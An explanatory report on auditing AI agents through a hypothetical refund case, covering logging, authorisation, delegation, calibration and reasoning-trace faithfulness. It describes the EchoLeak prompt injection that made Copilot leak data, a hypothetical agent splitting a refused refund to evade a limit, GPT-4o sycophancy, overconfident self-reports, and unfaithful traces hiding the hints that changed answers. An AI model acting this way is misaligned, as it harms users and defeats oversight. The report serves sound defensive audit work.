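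A provider might also substitute another model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a test from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. Using 200 requests costing less than 16 cents in total, it detected a substitution in 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, and the test never detected a 10% substitution. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, so the method can't be used for closed models.

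All these tests evaluate a service using many requests, so none can establish which model answered the lamp shop at 14:02 on March 6. No one can run them for a past day, either. The shop can run a cheap check every morning and save the result, so an investigator could at least see whether the service changed around the time of the refund.

### From records to causes

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework to connect this information to the causes of an incident. They borrowed the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes instead of stopping at the last person who made a mistake. Their chain has three kinds of cause:

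- **System factors** are already present before the task starts. They include training data, training methods, the system prompt and the scaffold.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a tool that is unavailable, or a web page with false or malicious text.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in what the agent does with its input. The agent may overlook something (observation), miss its significance (understanding), choose badly (decision-making) or carry out a good choice wrongly (action execution).

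Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable behaviour, without implying a human-like mind. The other factors contribute to cognitive errors, which come last in the chain.

They then set out which information can help to identify which kind of cause. In condensed form:

| Information | System | Context | Cognitive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | yes | | |
| User's prompt; outside information such as web pages | | yes | |
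| Logs of the scaffold's components | yes | | |
| Reasoning traces; the model's responses and actions; times and identifiers | yes | yes | yes |
| System documentation, change logs and code | yes | | |
| Exact version and settings; access to the model (mainly for rerunning the case) | yes | yes | yes |
| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | | yes | |

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Ezell and colleagues warn that the trace may not reflect how the model reached that answer.

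The refund fits this scheme fairly well. If someone had deleted the rule about asking, that would be a system factor. The customer's vague message is a contextual factor, and so is a failed lookup. If the rule and both orders reached the model, the remaining factor is a cognitive error of a type not yet known. The agent may have overlooked the table lamp, noticed it without realising that the message was ambiguous, or recognised the ambiguity and paid anyway.

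The table is too strict in giving outside information no role in identifying cognitive errors, because investigators can't say that the agent overlooked the table lamp unless they know the lamp was in its input. The table works better as a list of what to collect than as a rule for what each item can prove. Ezell and colleagues propose the framework but don't test whether investigators who use it find the right causes more often.

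The paper does apply it to a real vulnerability, EchoLeak, which researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot's model reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

Using public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify a problem at each level. The system factor was the scaffold's failure to filter the malicious input or the harmful output, and the contextual factor was the attacker's email in the inbox. The cognitive error is less clear, because the model may have thought the hidden commands were the user's, or recognised that they weren't and obeyed anyway. To go further, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces,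 and the change log for Microsoft's defences, including the patch. A log of the user's own prompts would not have recorded the attack, because the attacker's text came in by email.

### Changes need dates of their own

As with the bank's mortgage chatbot, the cause of a bad decision may be an earlier change to the system, and a single change can affect thousands of decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in its ChatGPT service, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

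- April 24–25: the company rolls out the update.
- April 27, late at night: it changes the system prompt to reduce the problem.
- April 28: it starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.

In less than a week, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different system prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, an investigator could not determine from the date alone which version a user got. OpenAI had released five major updates under that name in about a year. It admits that it did not proactively announce this update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information.

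The log of a change should also list each component separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial and may have caused the flattery only in combination. An investigator who found only "improved personality" in the log would not know which changes to test.

Developers who call a dated snapshot directly have more protection. Chauvin and colleagues monitored `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, among other endpoints, and detected no change in it between June and December 2025.

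A dated model snapshot does not record changes to the system prompt. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The change affected the version that answers posts on X, which began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A log of model versions would have shown nothing unusual that morning. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that it had circumvented the company's review process. xAI gave the approximate time of the change, so it evidently had some record of it, but it did not publish what exactly had changed or who did it.

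xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a prompt containing a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that this line did not appear in the published history. He attributed the omission to xAI updating the collection by hand, and recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

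In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page, which now uses the name SpaceXAI, listed the prompts as last updated on November 18, 2025. Either nobody had changed a prompt in ten months, or the public copy no longer matched what was running. xAI still disclosed more than Google DeepMind and Meta, which published no system prompts for their most advanced systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

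At the lamp shop, the software that puts a change into effect should also record it in the change log. Each entry needs the times the change started and finished taking effect, the component, the old and new versions, and the person who made the change. An employee who fixes a prompt at midnight may forget to log it, and an investigator most needs to find changes like that.

### The refund record so far

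With these fields, the shop's record of the model call that chose A-1024 could look like this:

```
INPUT, as sent to the model at 2026-03-06 14:02:09
system prompt     refund-prompt v14, hash 7c1e40, full text stored
                  contains the rule "ask which order"
conversation      1 customer message, 1 tool call, full text stored
tool results      find_orders: A-1024, A-1042 (2 of 2 orders)
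documents         returns-policy v6, hash b20d95, full text stored
memory            none
tool descriptions find_orders, issue_refund, hash 41aa7f
cut for length    nothing

VERSION
model requested   support-model-latest
model served      support-model-2026-02-17 (provider's statement)
settings          temperature 0.7, reasoning on
scaffold          build 318
safety filters    input v3, output v5
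tool versions     find_orders 2.3, issue_refund 1.8
last change       2026-03-02, scaffold build 317 to 318, entry 92
last model check  2026-03-06 06:00, no shift detected
```

The model requested the refund instead of asking the customer, even though the input contained both orders and the rule about asking. The investigator can therefore rule out a failed lookup, a shortened list and a deleted instruction.

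## Recording what the system did and on whose authority

The record so far shows that the model requested an $84 refund on A-1024. An investigator also needs to know what the scaffold and the payment service did with that request, and why each allowed it.

### One tool call from start to finish

A scaffold with good logging might write these entries for the refund, all under one call number:

```
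call c-7: issue_refund
14:02:10.705  requested  order A-1024, $84.00, reason "damaged"
14:02:10.711  checked    refund-limit v3: up to $100 without approval
14:02:10.712  allowed    $84.00 is within the limit
14:02:10.728  executed   sent to payment-service, request key c-7
                         before: paid $84.00, refunded $0.00
14:02:11.040  answered   succeeded, receipt R-5518, $84.00
14:02:11.302  confirmed  after: paid $84.00, refunded $84.00
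```

The "requested" entry should contain the arguments exactly as the model wrote them, and the "executed" entry should contain the message as the scaffold sent it. The two can differ, for example because many payment services take amounts in cents. The scaffold then has to convert $84.00 to 8400, and a bug in that conversion could pay the customer a hundred times too much. With only one entry, an investigator wouldn't know whether the model or the scaffold got the amount wrong.

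The log entry for the check should record the rule, its version and the values the scaffold compared, even when the scaffold refuses the action. Suppose the agent asks for a $140 refund, the scaffold refuses, and the agent then makes two $70 refunds on the same order. Each refund looks normal, and only the refusal just before them shows that the agent got around the limit. The log should also include what the scaffold told the model, because a model told "over the limit" is more likely to request a smaller amount than one told "ask a member of staff".

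*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends a similar set of fields, including the task behind the call, the inputs (minus sensitive fields), the outputs, the rule that matched, and the approval status. It also recommends links to the earlier events that led to the call, but warns that these take the most resources to record and search.

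If the call fails, the "answered" entry should include the full error, since an expired card and an overloaded server require different responses. A success reply shows only that the payment service accepted the refund, and the customer's bank could still reject it days later, so the scaffold reads the order again and records its new state in the last entry. The state before the call is also useful because it shows whether somebody had already refunded the order.

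The receipt, R-5518, comes from the payment service. It should give the order, the amount, the time and the account that made the request, so that the shop can compare it with the scaffold's version of events. (A later section covers signatures, which make a receipt hard to forge.)

### Attempts need their own entries

Writing only one entry per call is simpler, but it can make the log misleading. Suppose the scaffold writes its entry after the call. If the payment service pays the $84, but the connection fails before the reply arrives and the scaffold then crashes, the shop's log has no trace of a refund that the customer has received. If the scaffold instead writes its only entry before the call, refused and failed refunds look like real ones.

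If the log records requests and answers as separate entries, a request without an answer means that the outcome is unknown. The scaffold can then query the payment service for the outcome of the request with key c-7 and log the answer. Otherwise, it has to guess whether to send the refund again.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes code that wraps around each function the agent can call and writes one log entry before the call, one after it, and one if it fails. Tool developers then don't have to remember to add logging, which matters because Yu finds that current agent frameworks apply it inconsistently. Yu's design includes logging each call's parameters, but the paper's short code sample omits them from the entry it writes before a call. That entry contains only the time, the session, and the function's name, so it would show that the agent had tried to issue a refund,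 but not on which order.

Failed attempts can also be worth investigating. If an agent tries to open thirty other customers' orders and is refused each time, it has done no harm yet, but the shop should find out why it tried.

### Who authorised the refund

The "allowed" entry shows that the refund passed a rule. It doesn't show who gave the agent the power to make refunds at all. For that, the shop needs something like this:

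```
acted            refund-agent, scaffold build 318
account used     refund-agent (not shared)
acted for        the shop
asked by         customer C-310, message m-1
permission       create refunds, granted 2026-01-12 by head of support
limit applied    refund-limit v3: $100 per refund
earlier refunds  C-310, last 30 days: $0.00
approval         not required
```

Audit logs need separate fields for the agent that acted and the person or organisation it acted for. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a format that records both for each action.

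The refund's log entry also needs a field for who requested it. Surapani and colleagues treat the human user as the source of legitimate authority, so every later action should stay within what that user delegated. This works for a traveller who asks an agent to book a flight. It fits the lamp shop less well, because a customer can request a refund but can't authorise one. A log that listed C-310 as the party the agent acted for would suggest that the customer had approved their own refund.

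The running total is there because a limit on each refund doesn't limit their sum. An agent could pay one customer four refunds of $90 and pass the check every time. Surapani and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared ten families of security mechanism. None uses the agent's task to limit what information it may accumulate over many calls. They conclude that checks on single calls miss this excess, so only a later audit can detect it. A refund total is easy to compute, though, and the scaffold could check it before paying.

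Above $100, a member of staff has to approve. The record should include the approver's name, the text and pictures on the approval screen, and how long the screen was open before the click. Without the screen's contents, a reviewer can't tell what the approver was shown. If the screen displayed only "Damaged lamp, $140, approve?", the approver could not have noticed a second lamp, and the shop should fix the screen before it blames the employee. The record should also show who or what wrote the summary, because a summary by the same model that picked the order is likely to repeat any mistake the model made.

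Kühlewind and Birkholz include an example approval record that gives the agent's permissions before and after the change, the user who approved it, and the time. The record has no field for what the user saw, but a developer could store that in the linked record of the conversation.

### One account for everything

Many of these fields become useless if several programs share an account. Suppose the refund agent, the stock program and a script that runs at night all connect to the payment service as `svc-shop`. The payment service's entry for the refund gives `svc-shop` as the sender. The investigator has to work out from the times which program sent the refund, and may have to guess if two were running at 14:02. It is also unclear whether the $100 limit applied, since the night script may not have one. And if the shop cuts off the agent's account, it cuts off the other two as well.

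Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry a valid credential but can't be traced to a task that a person authorised. They consider such calls more dangerous than calls without a credential, because calls with a valid credential pass every formal check. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this kind of accountability. That goes too far, because a company that can trace its agents in nine environments out of ten also falls outside the 28%. The figure is still low enough to suggest that untraceable actions are common.

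If each agent has its own account, the log shows which program acted, but somebody still has to record who set up the agent and whom it acts for.

### Signed mandates instead of a checkout click

When people buy something on a website, they see the basket and the total before they click "Pay", and the click is evidence that they agreed. An agent that shops for someone leaves no such click. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, replaces it with a mandate, a digital statement that the buyer signs with a cryptographic key. If the buyer is present, the agent puts together the basket and the buyer signs a mandate for those items at that price. If not, the buyer signs one in advance that sets conditions, such as a limit of $90 for a floor lamp. If somebody disputes the purchase, the seller and the payment company can compare it with the mandate.

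The signature is better evidence than a click in one respect, because it covers the items and the price. A log of clicks may show only that someone pressed a button on a page whose contents have since changed.

A mandate signed in advance is weaker, because the agent makes the final choice. Surapani and colleagues point out that signatures can reliably prove that the holder of a key signed something, but not that a person understood and intended a particular result. Proving the latter is an open problem, which they say more cryptography cannot solve. In their example, a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, and an agent charges $847 to the traveller's card under a $1,500 limit. A payment service can check that the charge is under the limit, but not whether the flight was the cheapest.

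Likewise, if the lamp shop's head of support had signed a mandate for refunds of up to $100 on damaged goods, it would have covered a refund of $84 on A-1024 as well as one of $48 on A-1042.

### Following a task into another company

The refund involved one agent and two programs. Suppose the shop had also given its agent a tool for claiming damage costs from the courier, and that an agent run by the courier company handles those claims. The mistake would then have spread:

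```
trace t-77
span  parent  run by   operation
s1    none    shop     handle message from C-310
s2    s1      shop     find_orders
s3    s1      shop     issue_refund: A-1024, $84.00
s4    s1      shop     ask courier's agent to file claim: A-1024
k1    s4      courier  handle claim from shop
k2    k1      courier  find shipment: A-1024
k3    k1      courier  open damage claim: $84.00
```

Each line is a span, the record of one operation with a start and an end. Every span has its own identifier, and all but the first also have the identifier of their parent, the operation that started them. All seven share the trace identifier t-77.

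When the investigator discovers that the refund was for the wrong order, a search for t-77 also turns up an $84 claim for a lamp that arrived undamaged. Without the shared identifier, the shop's claim would look ordinary in the courier's log, and nobody would have reason to question it.

This works only if the shop's scaffold sends the identifiers t-77 and s4 with its request and the courier's software copies them into its own log. If the courier starts a new trace instead, the identifiers no longer connect the two logs. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, specifies how to pass identifiers along. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider it a reasonable basis but say it needs extensions to carry identities, delegations and permissions.

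Parent identifiers show which operation started another, but not why. The parent of the refund (s3) is s1 because the refund was part of handling the message. The identifiers don't show that the agent took the order number from the list in s2. Kühlewind and Birkholz instead use their parent field to point to an earlier event that motivated an action, such as the user's instruction. A reader has to know which meaning the parent field has in a log before drawing conclusions from it.

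The courier's agent also needs authority to act for the shop, and the shop should record how much it gave:

```
delegation  d-1, trace t-77, parent s4
from        refund-agent (shop)
to          claims-agent (courier)
may do      open one damage claim for A-1024, up to $84.00
expires     2026-03-06 15:00
```

This record helps to settle who is responsible. The courier's agent did what the shop asked, so the mistake is the shop's. If the agent had opened a claim for $840, it would have exceeded its authority and the courier would be responsible for the difference. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a similar dispute in which a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The request passes through three agents, belonging to the user, a booking agency and an airline, and without linked records the user can't tell which one made the mistake.

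### OpenTelemetry's common names

The shop and the courier can follow each other's logs more easily if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies a widely used format for traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for operations, such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, and for fields that record the agent's identifier and version, the model requested, the model that responded, the temperature and the type of any error.

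This covers much of the version record from the previous section, but it covers authority poorly. The fields for agents don't include who delegated a task, which limit applied or who approved an action, so the shop would have to add those fields.

The defaults are a bigger problem for an auditor. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, recording a tool call's arguments and result is optional, and a developer has to switch it on. The same goes for the messages and instructions in the model's input. OpenTelemetry warns that these are likely to contain personal data, so the default is sensible for a tool that developers mostly use to find slow or broken software. But with the standard fields alone, the refund would look roughly like this:

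```
execute_tool issue_refund    0.31 s    no error
```

Without the order number, this is less informative than the shop's original audit log entry. A company can therefore follow the conventions and still have no useful record of what its agent did.

The field names are not final. OpenTelemetry marks its AI conventions as in development, and a recent release replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to the database company Greptime (2026). The next release added details of tool calls, and the one after that added conventions for MCP. In June 2026, the project moved the conventions to a separate repository, which had not published an official release by August 21, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

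When a name in the conventions changes, a search for the old name in newer audit records finds nothing and gives no error, so an investigator could conclude that an event never happened. The shop should store the version of the conventions with every record and keep a list of the names that changed.

### A draft standard for auditing agents

Kühlewind and Birkholz want to fill the gap that OpenTelemetry leaves around authority. Their proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. It has four types of record:

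- Interaction records cover what passes between a person and an agent, including instructions, approvals and refusals.
- Action records cover calls to other programs, at the point where the action took effect.
- Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, and within what limits.
- Authorisation transition records show each change in an agent's permissions, such as an approval, an expiry or a withdrawal.

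The records of permission changes, read in order, show what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. A list of current permissions is less useful because they may have changed since the incident. If someone had raised the shop's refund limit from $50 to $100 on the morning of March 6, the records would show it.

Under the draft, an agent's records about itself can be useful, but they cannot by themselves prove anything to a third party, because the agent is what the auditor is investigating. Programs that receive the agent's requests therefore keep their own records, based on what arrived and not on what the agent reports. The draft covers investigations after the fact, not the use of records to stop an action in progress.

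Developers can't yet build to this design and be sure their systems will be compatible, because the field names are placeholders and the exact formats are left to future work. The current version, dated September 7, 2026, has no formal standing at the IETF and expires on March 11, 2027, unless its authors renew it. They had asked the IETF to start a working group. The request, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), argued that logs, traces and permission systems each record part of what happened, and that no common method joins them across organisations. The IETF declined the request on July 6.

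The need for these records seems real, even though their format isn't settled. A company can start recording the four types of information now under its own field names and convert them later. If it waits, it won't be able to recover the delegations it didn't record.

### Where to put the recorder

The shop also has to decide which program writes the records. This could be the model provider's, the scaffold, the payment service or a gateway, which is a program that passes messages between the scaffold and the services it calls.

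| Recorder | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's input and output; which model ran | Whether a requested call ran, except from the result the scaffold sends back |
| Scaffold | The input, requests, policy checks and replies | What happened inside the payment service; other programs' use of the same account |
| Gateway | Model and tool calls that pass through it, with times and errors | Work inside the scaffold; calls that go around the gateway |
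| Target program (here, the payment service) | Every request it receives, from any caller, and its effect | The conversation; the other order; the model's version |

The provider learns the outcome of a tool call from the scaffold, unless the tool runs on the provider's own servers. If the scaffold crashed after making a payment, or sent back a false result, the provider's records would be incomplete or wrong.

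A company can install a gateway once and get records from every team's agents. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells one, but Wang says it doesn't give a complete trace of an agent because it misses planning, document searches and tool calls that happen inside the application. TrueFoundry also offers a scaffold, so it benefits from the advice to record in both the gateway and the scaffold, but the advice also follows from the fact that a gateway can't record steps that don't pass through it.

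If the lamp shop can have only two recorders, it should choose the scaffold and the payment service. The scaffold has the list with both orders, which is needed to explain the mistake. The payment service has the best evidence of what was paid, and its record doesn't depend on the scaffold's log. The shop can compare the two logs once a day. If a refund has no matching tool call, either the scaffold failed to log something or another program used the agent's account. If a completed call has no matching refund, the customer may still be waiting for the money.

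Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that, even with two recorders, their design can't help if a service refuses to record what it did or if all the parties collude.

### File reads missing from Microsoft's audit log

A more ordinary failure is a recorder that misses some events without anyone noticing. When a user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file, Microsoft's audit log is supposed to show that Copilot opened the file on the user's behalf. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that the log sometimes had no record of the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives Korman's account.

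Korman noticed by chance that entries were missing from the log while testing a feature Pistachio was developing that relied on it. Users could therefore have caused the same gap by accident, and an employee about to join a competitor could cause it deliberately to read confidential files through Copilot without leaving evidence.

Microsoft rated the problem "important", one level below "critical", and scheduled a full fix for August 17. It told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. It also declined to give the flaw a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities, saying that customers didn't have to do anything. But a company that had relied on the log for an investigation might have needed to reopen it. Michael Bargury, who founded an AI start-up, had described the flaw before Korman reported it, at a security conference in August 2024, according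 to heise online's *AI assistant*.

Korman argues that any organisation that used Copilot before August 18, 2025 probably has an incomplete log, but doesn't say how many entries are missing. That number would be hard to work out from the log itself. Nobody had deleted or altered an entry, so a test for tampering would have found nothing wrong.

The design of the log made the gap harder to spot. The log gets a file-access entry when a person opens a file directly, but a Copilot entry when Copilot opens it. Korman thinks this is correct, since showing that the user had opened the file would be misleading. But when the Copilot entry was incomplete, there was no file-access entry to compare it with. The storage system could have written its own entry each time it handed over a file, naming Copilot as the reader and the user as the person Copilot was acting for.

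Korman found the gap by taking an action that should have left a log entry and then looking for the entry. The lamp shop could run the same test every morning by having the agent refund $1 on a dummy order and checking that the refund appears in both logs.

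## Recording confidence and reasons

The refund record so far covers four of the investigator's six questions. It doesn't yet show how sure the agent was that A-1024 was the right order, or why it chose that order. Both are harder to record than a tool call because software can't capture certainty or motive directly. The shop can only save what the model wrote or computed, and later check it against what happened.

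### Four numbers called confidence

Suppose the record contains the line "confidence: 0.95". The number could have come from any of four places.

A confidence value in the log could be a classifier's score. Some scaffolds use a small separate model to sort messages before they reach the agent. This classifier gives each label on a fixed list, such as "damaged", "late" and "wrong item", a score, and the scores add up to 1. A score of 0.95 for "damaged" means that label scored far higher than the others on the list, but it isn't evidence about which lamp broke.

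A confidence score could come from token probabilities. If the provider returns them, the scaffold can look up how likely the model was to write "A-1024" rather than "A-1042". This measures how predictable the text was, not how likely it is to be right. If the model has already settled on A-1024 in its reasoning trace, it will repeat the number with a probability close to 1, however poor the reasoning was. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested only models whose weights anyone can download in *Last Step Matters*, so that they could get these probabilities at every step.

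The number could also be one that the model wrote because the scaffold asked for it. This works with any model, but the number is just more text, and the model may not supply it in a usable form. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had agents write their confidence inside a tag, and recorded a neutral 0.5 when the tag was missing or malformed. In a web-shopping test, a small untrained model produced a proper tag in only 8% of samples. Most of the confidence values in a log of that test would be 0.5s that the model never wrote, and a reader might not know this unless the log noted the default.

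Finally, the recorded confidence could be the level of agreement among repeated runs. For example, the scaffold gives the model the same input eight times and counts how often it picks A-1024. This measures how stable the choice is, but if the model tends to take whichever order comes first in the list, all eight runs may agree on the wrong lamp. The method also costs eight times as much. The shop has to disable the refund tool during the extra runs so that the customer doesn't get eight refunds.

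Even two numbers of the same kind may refer to different events. An agent could be 95% sure that the payment service will accept the refund, that A-1024 is the order the customer means, or that the customer will end up satisfied. The log entry therefore needs more than the number:

```
confidence   0.95
kind         stated by the model
about        A-1024 is the order the customer means
asked        before issue_refund, question conf-q v2
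```

These labels are especially important when another program acts on the reported confidence. Staff may learn to discount an agent that always reports high confidence. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that a second agent uses the number automatically, so an error can bias every later decision in the same direction.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of outputs that prove right. If confidence is well calibrated, refunds at 0.95 should be right about 95% of the time. The shop has to check this across many refunds, because a single mistaken refund doesn't prove that a confidence of 0.95 was wrong.

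The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an analyst sorts the outputs into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |confidence − accuracy|

Suppose staff at the shop have checked 300 of the agent's refunds:

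| Stated confidence | Refunds | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 170 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 66 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

The ECE is (200/300)(0.10) + (100/300)(0.04) = 0.08.

If a rule sends every refund with a stated confidence below 0.90 to a person, staff get the 100 refunds at 0.70, of which 34 are wrong. The agent pays the other 200 by itself. Based on their stated confidence of 0.95, the shop expects 10 mistakes among them but gets 30, nearly half of all 64 mistakes.

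The shop could correct the numbers by replacing 0.95 with 0.85 and 0.70 with 0.66. The confidence for every refund would then fall below 0.90, and staff would have to check all 300. This is the right result if the shop chose 0.90 because it can accept at most one mistake in ten, but checking every refund removes much of the reason for having an agent.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the number is useful for such a rule. The agent was right on 236 of the 300 refunds. If it had attached 0.787 to all of them, its ECE would be almost zero, but the rule could not separate good refunds from bad ones.

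For this reason, researchers also report how well confidence scores separate successes from failures. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The 300 refunds in the table have an AUROC of about 0.63.

All of this depends on knowing which refunds were right. Customers who receive too little will complain, but many who receive too much won't. If the shop counts every refund without a complaint as correct, the agent will look better calibrated than it is. Staff therefore need to check a random sample, including refunds the agent gave 0.95 confidence and that nobody has disputed.

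### How well agents predict their own success

Coding agents have greatly overestimated their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, most of which needed changes to several files. After each attempt, a second agent built on the same model read the proposed change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

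| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The confidence estimates were too high and barely distinguished working changes from broken ones. Estimates made before any code existed separated the two slightly better, but with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change raises the reviewing model's confidence. They also cite a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues that found overconfidence in every model tested. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates may be out of date.

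The wording of the question greatly affected the answer. When an agent was asked whether a change to a library catalogue's software was correct, it estimated an 85% chance that it was. When the instructions were to look for bugs, the estimate was 25%, because the agent found that another part of the program would drop the new field. The change did fail. The log entry above therefore includes the version of the question.

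Across all 100 tasks, the instruction to look for bugs cut GPT-5.2 Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. But it lowered the estimates for good and bad changes by almost the same amount, so it added no information. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates brought the ECE down to 0.01. A company that logs both confidence and outcomes can make a similar correction. This correction can't improve the AUROC, because it leaves the order of the estimates unchanged.

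Results were more encouraging on longer research tasks, but only at the last step. Li and colleagues had five models answer difficult questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. The confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 and beat every measure based on token probabilities in all 15 combinations of model and test. Halfway through, no measure averaged above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through.

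Li and colleagues' main explanation is that agents change direction. On one of the tests, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit switch, such as "let me try a different approach", and the average was 8.5 per run. In one successful run, the early confidence figures were about searches that the agent later abandoned. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 95% once it found the right person.

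Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final confidence number and starting again if it is low. This makes sense for research, where discarding an answer wastes only time. At the lamp shop, the final number would arrive after the customer had the money, so the scaffold has to request one just before the refund. It is unclear whether a number at that point would be reliable, because the timing results come from runs of at least 11 steps and a refund takes far fewer.

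Developers can also train an agent to report its confidence more accurately. Hathidara rewarded a small model for stating, at each step, a confidence that matched whether the whole task eventually succeeded. In a simulated household, the model's ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. On recorded runs from three environments, the AUROC rose from around 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85.

Some of that gain may be less impressive than it looks. A predictor that used only the step number and output length, not the stated confidence, did at least as well as the trained model in two of the three environments. The trained agent mostly learned which tasks it tends to fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Knowing which tasks are hard would still help the shop, because a message that fits two orders is a hard task from the start.

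Before training, the spread of the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, the same measure was worse than chance in two of the environments, because the model had become most certain on steps that failed. A company can't assume that an earlier version's calibration applies to a new version of the model, even if the log field has the same name.

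*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead proposes feeding the numbers from a whole run, including how they change from step to step, into a simple model that produces one calibrated figure. When Li and colleagues combined five measures in their own way, the result was no better than the stated confidence alone. Logging the number from each step adds little overhead, so a company can keep them all and test both methods on its own cases.

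### The trace, the summary and the explanation

A log field called "reasons" may contain the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, or an explanation. Some providers return the trace, and others return a summary, partly to prevent leaks of sensitive content. An explanation is new text that the model writes when someone asks about the decision afterwards.

Some providers return the trace only in encrypted form. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) counts this as no access, since the customer's software can't use it. The paper lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral among the providers that gave developers the full trace in early 2026.

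The record should state what kind of reasoning text it contains, such as a full trace or a summary. If a summary doesn't mention a table lamp, the model may never have written about the lamp, or the provider may have cut that sentence, and only the full trace can show which happened.

### Does the trace mention what changed the answer?

A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects what influenced the model's answer. Researchers can't read the true influences from a log, but they can create one and see whether the trace mentions it. Anthropic did this in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes and extends. The test has four steps:

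1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a line about a professor who favours B.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a detailed trace isn't necessarily faithful. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model in training for exploiting hints, it exploited them more often but mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

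Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six types of hint. The models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the hint types, appeals to the model's own earlier answer had the lowest rate, at 35.5%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

These percentages are less precise than they look because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates differ much more between models than between methods, so a company should test its own model rather than rely on an average.

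An investigator who has only the agent's reply is in a worse position. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading one:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

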